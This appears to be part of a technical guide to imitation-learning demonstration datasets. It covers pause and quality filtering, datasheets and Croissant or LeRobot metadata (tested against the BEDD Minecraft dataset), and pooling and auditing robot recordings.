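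A simple test is to compare the pictures at the start and end of a pause. If the scene has changed, as it does when the cow walks in, the pause should stay. This test does not work for the crease, which looks the same throughout, so it also helps to check whether most demonstrators pause at that point. If they do, the pause is probably part of the task. A team that is still unsure can shorten long pauses to half a second instead of deleting them, and publish the original recordings so that others can choose differently.

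Pauses also affect the filters. Sorting by length ranks a demonstration lower if the demonstrator stops to think, while DemInf may rank it higher. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses before scoring.

### What a filter throws away

Most of these filters favour demonstrations that are quick, common or easy for the current policy to copy. This does little harm on the nut task, because the nut is either on the rod or not, and it doesn't matter if every robot puts it there in the same way. In a task where success is harder to define, the slow or unusual demonstrations may be the best ones.

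Suppose that 90 of 100 waterfall players pour their water off the first ledge they find, which takes 75 seconds. The other 10 climb to a ledge with a better view, which takes 165 seconds. The average is 84 seconds, as in BEDD. Keeping only the shortest half of the demonstrations would remove all 10 climbers. DemInf might remove them too, because players who see the same hillside and walk in different directions look inconsistent. If people then judge the policy by the pictures it takes, filtering will have removed the most useful demonstrations.

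Demo-SCORE would need a judgement of which attempts succeeded. BEDD's automatic label counts any episode that the player ended by hand as a success, so it would favour demonstrations that resemble quick quitting. People could judge the attempts instead. The smallest version that Chen and colleagues tested needs 80 attempts, or about two hours of video for waterfalls of average length and nearly nine hours for houses. That is a manageable amount to watch, but it only helps if the first policy sometimes builds a decent house.

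Zhu and colleagues train a program with reinforcement learning and replace human recordings with its cleaner ones. This makes the problem worse, because their reward penalises the robot's hand for leaving the straight line to its target. That suits picking up a cube, but a similar reward would penalise a player who walks away from a waterfall to find the best view. The method also needs a written reward, which a fuzzy task doesn't have.

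None of the experiments described here tested this objection properly, because they all used tasks with a clear success criterion, such as putting a can in a bin, fitting a nut on a rod or opening a microwave. The nearest exception is a set of recordings in which members of the public fetched sweets with a robot. Experts rated those demonstrations from 0 to 3, and DemInf's ranking matched their ratings better than those of the other methods did. But the ratings concerned how well people did a simple job, and the resulting policies earned points for things anyone can count, like returning exactly one sweet.

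Keeping the unusual recordings is also risky. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the 75 demonstrations with the most unusual hand paths included 51 from the least skilled operators and 2 from the most skilled, and they produced the worst policy. Unusual movements were mostly clumsy in that task, but in a village they could be clumsy or inspired, and a score based on movement cannot separate the two.

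The findings about tremor and noisy actions should carry over best, since tremor is rarely a deliberate choice, while those about length and consistency carry over much less well. For village houses, a cautious team would have people remove the houses that broke the rules, and would compare lengths only within one contractor's episodes, so that careful builders aren't compared with hasty ones. It would store any quality score with the recording rather than delete the recording. Before relying on the filter, it would train one policy on the filtered data, one on a random selection of the same size and one on all the data, then ask people to compare the resulting houses without knowing which policy built each one.

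## Writing the datasheet and the machine-readable metadata

People who download a dataset years later usually can't ask the team that made it what happened during recording, so they depend on what the team wrote down. The team can write a datasheet, with prose answers to standard questions, and metadata, which describes the dataset in a fixed format that software can read.

### Where datasheets came from

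Timnit Gebru and six colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first posted in 2018 and published in 2021. They took it from electronics, where manufacturers supply components with a sheet of operating limits, test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups:

| Group | What the team has to explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why it made the dataset and who paid |
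| Composition | What the dataset contains, and what is missing or wrong |
| Collection process | Who collected the data, how, when and for what pay |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the team changed or removed, and whether it kept the originals |
| Uses | What the data suit, and what nobody should use them for |
| Distribution | How others can get the data, and under what licence |
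| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and answers questions |

Gebru and her colleagues designed datasheets mainly for dataset users, who need the answers to decide whether a dataset suits their purpose, and dataset creators, who benefit from having to think about their own choices. They also hoped to help policymakers, journalists and the people whose data a dataset contains. The benefit to creators is a good reason to read the questions before recording begins, since a team that knows it will have to describe its demonstrators may recruit them differently.

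### Testing BEDD's answers

The 2023 BEDD paper has a datasheet in its appendix. Other parts of the appendix describe the data in more detail, so a reader can check many of the datasheet's answers against them.

The answers on motivation are mostly clear. They give the original purpose, the 2022 contest, and list nine creators and the funders of each part. They also describe the recordings as a set of successful demonstrations, but about 5% of episodes ended in death or a timeout.

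Under composition, the team answered "Not to our knowledge" when asked whether any information was missing from individual instances. A few pages later, the appendix reports that some episodes lack their first five minutes and that one has action labels for only a fraction of its video. The team knew about missing data, because it had tagged the episodes that a saving error left incomplete. Its answer about errors is much better. There, the team describes contractors who did a task incorrectly, refers readers to the known problems and admits that nobody checked the whole dataset by hand.

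BEDD's datasheet has no separate group of questions for preprocessing, only one question about cleaning. The team answered that it did none and that all data appear exactly as collected, which isn't quite right. OpenAI removed information from the action files to comply with the contest rules, and the team is withholding any narration the recorder picked up. The appendix also mentions filters for valid and complete episodes but doesn't explain what they removed. These steps may all have been sensible, but someone who believes the files are untouched has no reason to look for missing data.

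The datasheet's answers about collection give the dates, the number of contractors and their pay. They also estimate that the people who later compared videos earned about $15 an hour, assuming 15 minutes per comparison. Elsewhere, the appendix reports that a comparison took about five minutes, so the real rate was nearly $44 an hour. The datasheet omits Gebru's questions about ethical review and consent, but the job advertisement partly fills this gap by showing what applicants learned about the recording before they started.

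The weakest answer concerns future uses. Asked whether anything about the data's composition or collection might affect them, the team wrote that it did not believe so, because paid contractors and high-quality crowd workers had produced the data. But payment has little to do with how varied a group is. All the instructions were in English, and the advertisement called for native fluency. The team also recorded no demographic information, so researchers cannot use BEDD to study whether ideas of a beautiful waterfall differ between countries.

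The team discusses both limitations at the end of the appendix. It also gives a good reason there for not recording demographics, which is that leaving them out makes contractors harder to identify. The datasheet should have included that explanation and a list of unsuitable uses.

BEDD is free to download under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The human judgements are on Zenodo, a research repository, and have a DOI, a permanent identifier that still works if the files move. The demonstrations are on an OpenAI server and have no DOI. *Curate, Connect, Inquire* (Zhou, Modak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset whose GitHub download link no longer works. The link to BEDD's demonstrations, which make up the larger part of the dataset, could also break if OpenAI reorganised its server.

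For maintenance, the team gives an email address and offers to accept improvements to its code. It reports no erratum, but the appendix has a more useful list of odd episodes with their file names. A user can watch those recordings, check the team's judgment and leave them out, which a general warning about noise would not allow. The team deserves credit for naming its faulty files, because doing so makes BEDD look worse than datasets whose makers didn't look for any.

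The contradictions probably arose because the team treated the form and the detailed appendix as separate jobs. The team could have avoided most of them by filling in the form last and citing the relevant part of the appendix after each answer.

### Extra questions for demonstrations

Gebru's questions are meant for any dataset, so they leave out matters specific to demonstrations, such as the control rate and the end signal.

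Zhou and colleagues found no shared metadata scheme for robot datasets, so they wrote a report template for laboratories at the University of Texas. It covers the robot's model and sensors, the experimental method, the participants' tasks, the processing and the quality checks. Researchers use an appendix for anything the template doesn't cover, and details that keep appearing there are added to the template.

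The table below lists eleven additional questions for demonstration datasets, with answers for BEDD. The last column shows what BEDD's datasheet and appendix leave out.

| Question | BEDD | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| What exact instructions did demonstrators receive? | Full text for each task, with an example video | Whether the text changed during collection |
| What could they see and hear? | The game's picture | Window size, brightness, whether the sound was on |
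| How many steps does the recorder save each second? | 20 | Missing from the datasheet |
| What does each action value mean? | Key presses and mouse movements | Units, and how an open menu changes their meaning |
| How did demonstrators end an episode? | By quitting through the menu | Why the appendix also describes a snowball |
| What counts as success? | The player ended the episode by hand | Whether the result was any good |
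| Who recorded each episode? | 20 contractors and 3 team members, with aliases in the file names | Whether each alias is one person, and which belong to the team |
| How experienced were they? | The contractors had recorded other Minecraft datasets | Hours of play, skill at building |
| Where did each episode start? | The type of landscape for each task | The number that generates each map |
| Which attempts did the team discard? | No answer | How many, and why |
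| Which software made the recordings? | A closed-source modification of Minecraft | Version numbers of the game and the recorder |

Some gaps are easy to fill later. Anyone with the files can work out the control rate, and the team could still explain the aliases. But nobody can reconstruct the discarded attempts or software versions unless someone logged them at the time.

The number of discarded attempts affects how to interpret the recordings that remain. Suppose two teams each publish 100 recordings of people folding a napkin without tearing it. The first team recorded 105 attempts, while the second recorded 300 and discarded 200 because the napkin tore. The published recordings could look the same, but the second team's task was much harder, or its napkins were much weaker. A robot that succeeds a third of the time would match the second team's demonstrators but do much worse than the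 first team's.

In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) report a 100% success rate for 22,500 simulated robot demonstrations recorded by programs instead of people. They explain that they kept only successful episodes, so the figure does not measure how reliable the programs were.

Knowing which software version recorded each file helps users correct for recorder bugs. If an update in June made every action label two steps late, a user could shift the labels in only the affected files. BEDD's cave instructions mention a recorder version called "find-cave", which suggests that each task had its own version, but the appendix does not describe the differences.

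The answers that are the same for the whole dataset belong in the datasheet. Those that vary between episodes, such as the demonstrator, the starting point, the software version and the outcome, belong in a table with one row per episode, where a program can use them to select data. A second table can hold one row per alias, with a rough measure of experience such as "over 500 hours of play". This measure is more useful for training than a demonstrator's age or home town, and it reveals less about them.

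### Croissant

A program that combines datasets needs their metadata in a standard format, because it cannot rely on datasheets written in different ways. Croissant is one such format, published by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) sets out version 1.1, released in January 2026. A Croissant file is a text file of labelled values, and many of the labels come from vocabularies that other software already uses. It has four kinds of content:

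1. General information, including the name, description, creator, licence and publication date.
2. The dataset's files, with their locations and formats. Each can have a checksum, which is a code calculated from the file's contents that shows whether they have changed.
3. The structure of the records, such as which columns a table has and what type of value each holds.
4. Responsible-AI information, such as known biases, limitations and intended uses.

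An extract for BEDD might look like this. It leaves out the web addresses, the file list and other required entries.

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "BEDD demonstrations",
  "description": "People doing four tasks in Minecraft",
  "rai:dataLimitations": "Some players did not stop after finding a cave. All instructions were in English.",
  "rai:hasSyntheticData": false,
  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
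    "@type": "prov:Activity",
    "prov:label": "Recording by contractors, April to July 2022"
  },
  "recordSet": {
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "episodes",
    "field": {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "episodes/ended_by_player",
      "dataType": "sc:Boolean",
      "description": "True if the player quit through the menu"
    }
  }
}
```

The prefixes show which vocabulary each label comes from. For example, "rai" marks the responsible-AI vocabulary, whose first version appeared in MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024).

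Version 1.1 adds a standard way to record provenance, meaning where data came from and who or what produced them. A team can attach this record to the whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. In AgentNet, the collection of computer tasks, people recorded the clicks, but Claude wrote the reasoning that precedes them. If each column had a provenance record, a user who wants only human data could find and drop the reasoning. Provenance records can also link every BEDD episode to a contractor's alias.

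The new version also has standard codes for conditions of use, such as "non-commercial use only". The codes let a program check whether a planned use is allowed, but they do not stop anyone from downloading the files and ignoring the conditions. MLCommons therefore goes too far in describing Croissant as an active enforcer of such rules.

The format's main weakness for demonstrations is that it has no standard terms for the extra questions above. One team can create a column called "ended_by_player" and explain it in the description, as in the extract. Another might call its column "success" and fill it in after watching every video. A person can tell from the descriptions that the columns mean different things, but a program that merges the datasets may not detect the difference. Teams can borrow terms from another vocabulary, but roboticists would first have to agree on one, and the specification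 leaves it to each user's software to interpret the terms.

In 2025, NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* allowed authors to describe only the dataset and its files if Croissant couldn't handle an unusual file type. Such a record wouldn't show where an episode ends or what an action contains.

### The NeurIPS requirement

NeurIPS, which hosted the BASALT contests, already required a Croissant file with every dataset submission, and in May 2026 it extended the requirement to responsible-AI metadata. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) explain that the aim is to help researchers judge when they can use a dataset and to reduce misuse and misleading conclusions.

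An earlier version of the conference's guidelines from NeurIPS listed 20 responsible-AI fields for authors to fill in where relevant. The later version from NeurIPS requires eight:

- limitations
- biases
- personal or sensitive information
- use cases, with evidence that the data suit them
- social impact
- whether the dataset contains synthetic data
- source datasets
- how people or software collected, processed and labelled the data

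Leaving these out can be grounds for rejection. Authors can refer to a section of the paper if an answer doesn't fit the format.

The shorter list is easier to complete, and its last item covers many of the removed fields. However, the list no longer requires a maintenance plan, including who will make corrections. A dataset of demonstrations may need corrections for years as users find misread instructions and late labels.

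Hosting sites can generate the general information and often the file structure, but authors have to add the responsible-AI fields themselves.

### LeRobot's metadata files

Many robotics teams use the LeRobot format. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, version 3 combines many episodes into larger data and video files. Its metadata records where each episode starts and ends, so users don't have to work out the boundaries themselves, as the BEDD team had to before it published its list of episodes. Anyone who copies the videos without the metadata loses those boundaries.

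One file, "info.json", describes the dataset as a whole. If a team recorded the 1,600 napkin folds from the earlier plan by teleoperating a cheap robot arm, and each fold took 30 seconds, part of the file might look like this:

```json
{
  "codebase_version": "v3.0",
  "robot_type": "so_follower",
  "fps": 30,
  "total_episodes": 1600,
  "total_frames": 1440000,
  "total_tasks": 1,
  "features": {
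    "action": {
      "dtype": "float32",
      "names": ["shoulder_pan", "shoulder_lift", "elbow_flex",
                "wrist_flex", "wrist_roll", "gripper"]
    }
  }
}
```

Another file, "stats.json", gives the average, spread, minimum and maximum of each measurement. Training programs use these values to put different measurements on a similar scale. Other files hold the task descriptions and the length of each episode.

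This is enough to load the data and start training, but not to judge the data. The sample includes each joint's name, but not the unit of its values or whether they are the positions the operator commanded or the ones the arm reached. The visualisation program Rerun reads 13 fields from an older version of the file, none of which covers success, the demonstrator or the instructions.

The LeRobot format has no built-in field for success labels. Teams can add a column for them, but it is easy to leave out. Cherepanov and colleagues released their demonstrations both in LeRobot and in RLDS, an older format. The RLDS copy is 287 gigabytes and includes rewards and information about success, while the LeRobot copy is 26 gigabytes and omits the rewards. Because the two copies have no shared episode identifiers, users cannot safely attach the success information from one to the other.

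Since Croissant and LeRobot cover different things, a robot dataset should have both, along with a datasheet:

| Information | Datasheet | Croissant | LeRobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, funding and consent | Yes | Partly | No |
| Licence | Yes | Yes | Not in "info.json" |
| Frame rate and joint names | If the team adds them | As free text or custom fields | Yes |
| Episode boundaries | If the team explains them | Custom fields | Yes |
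| Success | If the team defines it | Custom field | Custom column |
| Text given to demonstrators | If the team includes it | As free text | No |

Teams should write each fact in one place and generate the other copies from that record. Otherwise, someone may correct the frame rate in "info.json" but leave the old value in the datasheet.

### How complete documentation is

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers that introduce datasets, most of them popular on Hugging Face. It checked each paper for 30 Croissant fields, 10 with general information and 20 about responsible AI. The average paper contained 19.2 of them. Question-answering papers had the most, 21.0 on average, and robotics papers had the fewest, 17.7.

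People checked the results for 102 of the papers. A language model's results for the other 500 had no human review.

| Field | Human-checked papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Biases | 74% | 49% |
| Plan for maintenance | 51% | 35% |
| Annotators' demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| Dates of collection | 26% | 21% |
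| Handling of missing data | 13% | 5% |

These figures cover only the papers, and many datasets have other documentation on their download pages, which probably explains why only about a fifth of the papers stated a licence. The difference between robotics and other research areas is small, and some questions, such as the language of the content, may not apply to a robot arm. So the study doesn't prove that robotics teams are careless. But a robotics paper could fill in all 30 fields and still omit the end signal and the meaning of the actions, so the count may well understate how much a user has to guess.

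In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories against a list based mostly on Gebru's questions. Very few pages covered more than half of the list. Although posted in 2025, the study was published in 2023, so it describes older practice.

The pages were best at explaining what the data were for and worst at explaining how people had collected and processed them. Only 19 of the 100 gave the dates of collection, 8 described who had collected the data and their pay, 2 named uses to avoid, and none had an erratum. BEDD's datasheet is better than most of these pages despite its contradictions. It gives the dates and the pay, and its list of odd episodes serves much the same purpose as an erratum.

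### Drafting the answers with a language model

Much of this work is finding facts that a team has already written down, so it seems suitable for a language model. Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in the 30 fields for each paper, then asked volunteers to check the drafts for 102 of them. The volunteers judged 83.4% of the answers fully correct, which leaves about five fields per draft that were partly or wholly wrong.

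Of the faulty answers, 43% were incomplete, about 20% contained information that belonged in another field, and only 10% were made up, or about one invented answer in every two drafts. Some fields have no clear right answer. For example, the volunteers could not agree on who counts as a dataset's publisher. For BEDD, it could be NeurIPS, which published the paper; OpenAI, which hosts the demonstrations; or the creators' own institutions.

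The team then compared 24 systems on 88 of the human-checked papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 out of 1, the best of the systems the team ranked. Systems that split the work into several steps all did worse than the same model in a single pass. They left 11% to 15% of the responsible-AI fields empty when the paper contained the answer, compared with 2.4% for the single pass. A datasheet answer often combines facts from several parts of a paper, and dividing the work makes those facts easier to miss. Newer models would probably score higher.

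People who check a draft may also accept too much of it. Arda and colleagues first created reference answers by having people correct drafts from Sonnet 4.5, then created a second set for ten papers using drafts from GPT-5.4. Against the second set, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Part of this may be harmless, since two differently worded answers can both be right. But it suggests that people corrected the obvious mistakes and let plausible answers stand. An author checking a machine-written datasheet before a deadline will probably do the same.

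A better model can't supply facts that nobody recorded. BEDD's appendix, for example, doesn't say how many attempts the team discarded. A model might also copy the team's answer that nothing is missing. Asking it to list every datasheet answer that conflicts with another part of the paper would be more useful. A capable model should flag the missing openings and the short action file, and the team can then decide which statement is right.

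Software that reads the data files can provide other facts more reliably. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for generating Croissant metadata, which NeurIPS recommends for describing a folder of files automatically. Software can count frames and calculate checksums without judgement, but questions about purpose, consent and unsuitable uses require it. Gebru and her colleagues opposed automating datasheets because creators would then skip thinking about the answers. A sensible division of the work is for software to fill in whatever it can measure, for the collectors to answer the questions about people and purpose, and for a language model to look for gaps and contradictions.

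### Do forms invite box-ticking?

A required form gives authors a reason to fill in every box, even with answers that help no one. The NeurIPS rules could have this effect, because reviewers check that the responsible-AI information is present and the conference's validator checks that the file is complete and loads. Neither check shows whether an answer is true, so BEDD's "Not to our knowledge" would pass both.

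In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) audited the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices. For each question, they distinguished a plain "yes" from a "yes" with evidence. A statement that participation was voluntary is a plain "yes". If the documentation also includes the message participants received, readers can judge whether those participants were really free to refuse. Hutiri and colleagues stress that even a good answer shows only what the documentation contains, not that the dataset meets an ethical standard.

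BEDD's job advertisement is evidence of this kind. Readers can see that it didn't mention AI training, which they couldn't have learned if the team had written only that contractors knew about the recording.

Forms seem to affect what teams provide. Rondina and colleagues found that 92% of the datasets on Hugging Face and all of those at the UC Irvine repository had links to papers or systems using the data, but none on Kaggle or OpenML did. They attribute differences like this to whether a site has a place for the information. A link is much easier to provide than a thoughtful account of bias, so the finding is stronger evidence that forms help with simple facts than that they help with difficult questions.

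For the difficult questions, the guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* tells authors to be specific, for instance by describing the actual mix of annotators instead of writing that there may be demographic bias. Applied to BEDD, the difference would look like this:

| Field | Answer that fills the box | Answer that helps a user |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | The data may contain noise. | In 67 FindCave episodes, the player does not stop after finding a cave. Leave these out when training a policy to end the task. |
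| Biases | The contractors may not represent all players. | The 20 contractors came through an English advertisement that called for native fluency. We did not record age, gender or country. |
| Use cases | Imitation learning. | Training policies for four Minecraft tasks. The success label shows that a player quit by hand, not that the house was good. |
| Personal information | None. | We do not release voices. Aliases in the file names can link recordings by the same player. |

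The answers on the right are longer, but someone who knows the dataset could write all four in ten minutes.

Forms also take time, some of which might be better spent watching recordings. Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors in the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track reported difficulties with submission, mainly because of hosting and Croissant. This is a reason to keep the required list short and let software handle the file structure, but not to drop the questions about how people made the data, which the repository study found were answered least often.

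A team can test its datasheet before publication by giving it to a colleague who did not work on the project. The colleague should try to load one episode, find the step at which the demonstrator finished, explain what one action value means, and name a use for which the data are unsuitable. Whenever the colleague has to ask for help, the team should add the answer to the datasheet.

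## Reusing and auditing a documented dataset

BEDD has only 778 episodes of house building, so a team training an agent to build houses may look for more. OpenAI had already released other recordings of people building houses in Minecraft, also at 20 steps a second and at the same resolution. These similarities alone don't show that the two datasets are safe to merge.

*Contractor Demonstrations*, a copy of OpenAI's notes on the earlier recordings, gives several reasons for caution. For version 8 of the recorder, OpenAI asked contractors to build simple houses from wood, dirt and sand, and to avoid stone. Many village houses contain cobblestone, so a policy trained on these recordings would learn to avoid a material it needs. The contractors had 10 to 15 minutes, but a timer in the recorder ended episodes after ten, cutting some short. OpenAI fixed the timer in version 9.1. Version 9 also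 supplied random materials, but the main building blocks were all oak or birch.

Knowing this, the team can still use the recordings. It could train the policy first on OpenAI's houses, to teach it to place blocks, and then on BEDD's, to teach it about style. It would leave out the version 8 episodes that stop near ten minutes. Without the notes, the team might have assumed that the builders left out roofs and stone by choice.

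### Pooling robot recordings

Robot datasets differ in more ways than Minecraft recordings do. Suppose two laboratories record people teleoperating robots to fold napkins, and both store the next target position of the robot's hand. A team pools the data without converting them, trains a policy on them, and runs it on laboratory A's robot.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | What B's data teach A's robot |
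|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Metres | Millimetres | To reach a thousand times too far |
| Origin | The robot's base | A corner of the table | To reach for the wrong spot |
| Point on the hand | Wrist | Fingertips, 12 cm lower | To push its fingers into the table |
| Gripper value of 1 | Open | Closed | To let go when it should grip |
| Steps a second | 30 | 15 | To move twice as fast |
| Camera | Above the table | On the wrist | To link actions with the wrong view |

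The speed doubles because a hand moving at 30 cm a second advances 1 cm per step in laboratory A and 2 cm in laboratory B.

Someone will soon notice the wrong unit. The other errors can stay hidden, because the policy can learn to identify each laboratory by its walls and use the right convention there. It may then pass its tests in both laboratories but mix up the conventions in a restaurant, which looks like neither.

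Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many types of robot. Allshire and colleagues write that its uneven quality and noisy metadata on language and actions make it hard to use. They are an experienced team, but they were presenting a dataset of their own and give no error rate for Open X-Embodiment.

Sometimes the metadata doesn't even identify the robot. Cadene and colleagues count 2,370 datasets in the LeRobot format whose robot type is "unknown", and call them faulty. These make up about one in seven of the datasets shared in that format and contain 170,706 episodes. Joint angles mean little unless the user knows which robot they came from, since the same six angles put the hands of two different arms in different places. A user can often recognise the robot in the video, but the video doesn't show how its owner calibrated it.

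Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ABC*, describe what careful pooling involves. They trained a model for robots with arms on a moving base, using 12 datasets that cover 17 types of robot or recording device. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Fix the version of each dataset, so that later changes by its owners cannot alter the training data.
2. Write a "frame contract" that defines every number in the dataset's states and actions. It gives the unit, the origin, the point on the hand, the rotation convention, the direction in which the gripper opens, the timing, and whether the number is a position, a movement or a speed.
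3. Convert the data with a program written for that dataset. The result is a list of 80 numbers per step, with 29 for each arm and 22 for the rest of the body.
4. Look for missing files first, then for impossible movements and frozen signals, then for gaps in the timestamps.
5. Keep the longest unbroken stretch of each episode that passes, and trim idle time from its ends.
6. Check the finished files with a separate program.

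If a robot lacks a part, the converter sets that part's values to zero, and training ignores them. If training used these zeros, recordings from arms bolted to a table would teach mobile robots to stand still.

Liang and colleagues never delete frames from the middle of a stretch, because the model plans 64 steps at a time and would learn any jump as a real movement. But keeping only the longest stretch can remove the end of a task. If a sensor freezes briefly two thirds of the way through a fold, the final third is lost. A team whose policies stop too early can check for this.

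Pooling also changes how much each recording counts. The team sampled examples from a source with $h$ hours in proportion to $h^{0.4}$, with a cap of 20% on any one source. A source with 30 hours gets about a quarter of the weight of one with 900, so each of its hours counts nearly eight times as much as an hour from the larger source. A mislabelled gripper in a small dataset can therefore do more damage than the dataset's size suggests.

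The final collection totals 5,166 hours. The team's experiments compare model designs, so they do not show how much the auditing helped.

Licences need the same attention. If eleven datasets allow commercial use and the twelfth doesn't, a company takes a legal risk by selling a policy trained on all twelve. If it removes the twelfth dataset after training, it has to retrain the policy.

### The policy that walks on

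An auditor usually starts from a fault in a policy and works back to the data. Suppose a policy trained on BEDD finds a cave, goes in and keeps walking. The list of odd episodes that Milani and colleagues published includes 67 in which a player did the same. These episodes, 1.2% of the 5,466 cave episodes, are an obvious possible cause.

According to OpenAI's notes, the alias at the start of a file name identifies the contractor, so one person very probably recorded all 67. They also record that contractors asked questions during the work and that the answers could change how they played. This contractor may have misread the instructions or received an answer that nobody published.

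A rough calculation shows how much the 67 episodes could matter. Under the assumptions used earlier, ordinary players spend about 305,000 steps inside caves and quit 5,080 times, while this contractor spends 80,000 steps there and never quits. A policy that has no memory and cannot recognise the contractor's recordings would learn to quit with a probability per step of

$$\frac{5{,}080}{385{,}000} \approx 1.3\% \quad\text{with the 67 episodes, and}\quad \frac{5{,}080}{305{,}000} \approx 1.7\% \quad\text{without them.}$$

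A policy without memory would stay in the cave for 3.8 seconds on average instead of 3.0, so the 67 episodes cannot explain why such a policy wanders for minutes. They could explain why a policy with memory does, because nearly all the ordinary episodes are over by the time a player has been in a cave for half a minute. The policy then learns what to do next almost entirely from this contractor.

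The auditor should first rule out causes of the policy's failure to quit that are easier to check. The policy may be unable to press Escape, since VPT's list of keys doesn't include it. It may always take its most likely action, and so never quit when quitting has a probability of only 1.7%. Or it may have learned not to quit from the web videos used to train VPT, where people playing for fun have no reason to quit when they find a cave.

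If none of these is the cause, the auditor can test the link directly by retraining. The auditor trains one policy on all the data, one without the 67 episodes, and one without 67 other cave episodes chosen at random. The third policy is a control, needed because any change to the data alters a policy a little. Each version needs several training runs. The auditor then counts how often each policy quits within ten seconds of entering a cave.

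With 100 cave visits per version, chance could easily explain a rise from 30% to 35% but would be unlikely to explain a rise to 50%. BEDD has only 11 test maps per task, so the auditor should use new maps and save the test maps for the final evaluation. The experiment would also test the BEDD team's belief that these episodes are harmless.

### Tracing behaviour to particular demonstrations

Often the documentation doesn't indicate which demonstrations are suspect. The auditor could then retrain the policy repeatedly, leaving out a different demonstration each time, but for the cave task this would take 5,466 training runs. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the results of this retraining from a single trained policy.

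Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $\ell_i$ the loss on demonstration $i$, and $f$ the logarithm of the probability that the policy quits in a particular cave. Removing one of $n$ demonstrations changes $f$ by about

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

The two gradients measure how $f$ and the loss respond to small changes in the weights. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, accounts for how strongly the demonstrations as a whole constrain the weights. A large positive result means that the policy would be more likely to quit if it had not been trained on demonstration $i$. The auditor can rank all the cave episodes by this result and check whether the 67 are near the top.

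The estimate assumes that training has reached the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of large networks. $H$ is also far too large to compute for them, so software approximates it. Such estimates can be unstable, as the repeated calculations with CUPID showed.

Removing demonstrations one at a time can also hide the effect of a group of similar ones. If the auditor removes one of the 67 episodes, the policy still learns to walk on from the other 66, so each episode may look harmless even if the group is not. Ranking demonstrations cannot identify a cause outside them, such as a missing key.

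Some policies are much easier to trace to particular recordings. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent from UniTeam, which scored higher on FindCave than any other team in the 2022 contest. The agent searches the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copies the player's next actions. It searches again when the two situations become too different, or after 128 steps. An auditor could use a log of these searches to identify whose recording the agent was copying when it walked past the exit, but not to learn why the similarity network rated that recording as the closest match.

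A fault can also come from the settings or software used to make a recording. In *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026) extended a testing program to automatically save which settings and software produced each recording of a small wheeled robot in simulation. Users can then search for the settings that produced a given file. The team warns that some of this information is easy to lose, such as undocumented default settings and details that a robot makes available only when it starts up.

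### What an outsider can check

Test results mean less if a policy has already seen the test. Minecraft generates each map from a number called a seed, and BEDD publishes the seeds of its test maps but not those of the demonstrations. An outsider therefore cannot compare the two lists. If the recorder picked seeds at random from 0 to 99,999, where nearly all the test seeds lie, the chance that at least one cave episode used a test map would be

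$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{11}{100{,}000}\right)^{5{,}466} \approx 45\%.$$

If the seeds were picked from Minecraft's full range, the chance of a shared map would be practically zero. One shared map would hardly change the results, but publishing the seeds would show whether there is one. OpenAI's earlier recordings include a saved copy of the game, from which a user can read the seed, but BEDD's datasheet lists only videos and action files.

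Datasets made later can also overlap with the test maps. *CraftSight Minecraft*, a set of labelled pictures, includes a frame of an agent in the village with seed 29342, one of BEDD's test maps for house building. If a team trains a vision network on these pictures and then tests its builder in that village, the training data will include a picture of the test map. The dataset gives the frame's seed, so the team can find the frame and leave it out.

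Documentation also determines whether a demonstrator can withdraw. ABC-130K includes an anonymous ID for each operator, and BEDD's file names contain aliases, so either team could find one person's recordings if it kept a list matching these to real people. OpenAI sometimes asked contractors to change their usernames for particular jobs, so a search for a single name might miss some files. Removing a recording from copies of the dataset is harder. Fixing the version of a dataset, as Liang and colleagues did, makes an experiment repeatable, but a withdrawn recording then stays in the training data until someone deliberately updates the version.

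BEDD has an MIT licence, and its datasheet lists no third-party restrictions based on intellectual property. But the team can license only the rights it holds, and every frame shows a game that belongs to Microsoft, so a company that wants to republish the videos should also check Microsoft's terms.

### Whether the files still exist

BEDD's demonstrations may not all still be available to download. An April 2025 copy of OpenAI's page for *Video PreTraining (VPT)* still links to an index of recordings for each of the four tasks, but that doesn't prove the files are there. About 16% of the older OpenAI recordings that the Hugging Face user tried to convert were missing, though the share for BEDD could be higher or lower. Anyone planning to use the dataset should first run a program to check that each file exists on the server, which can be done without downloading the files.

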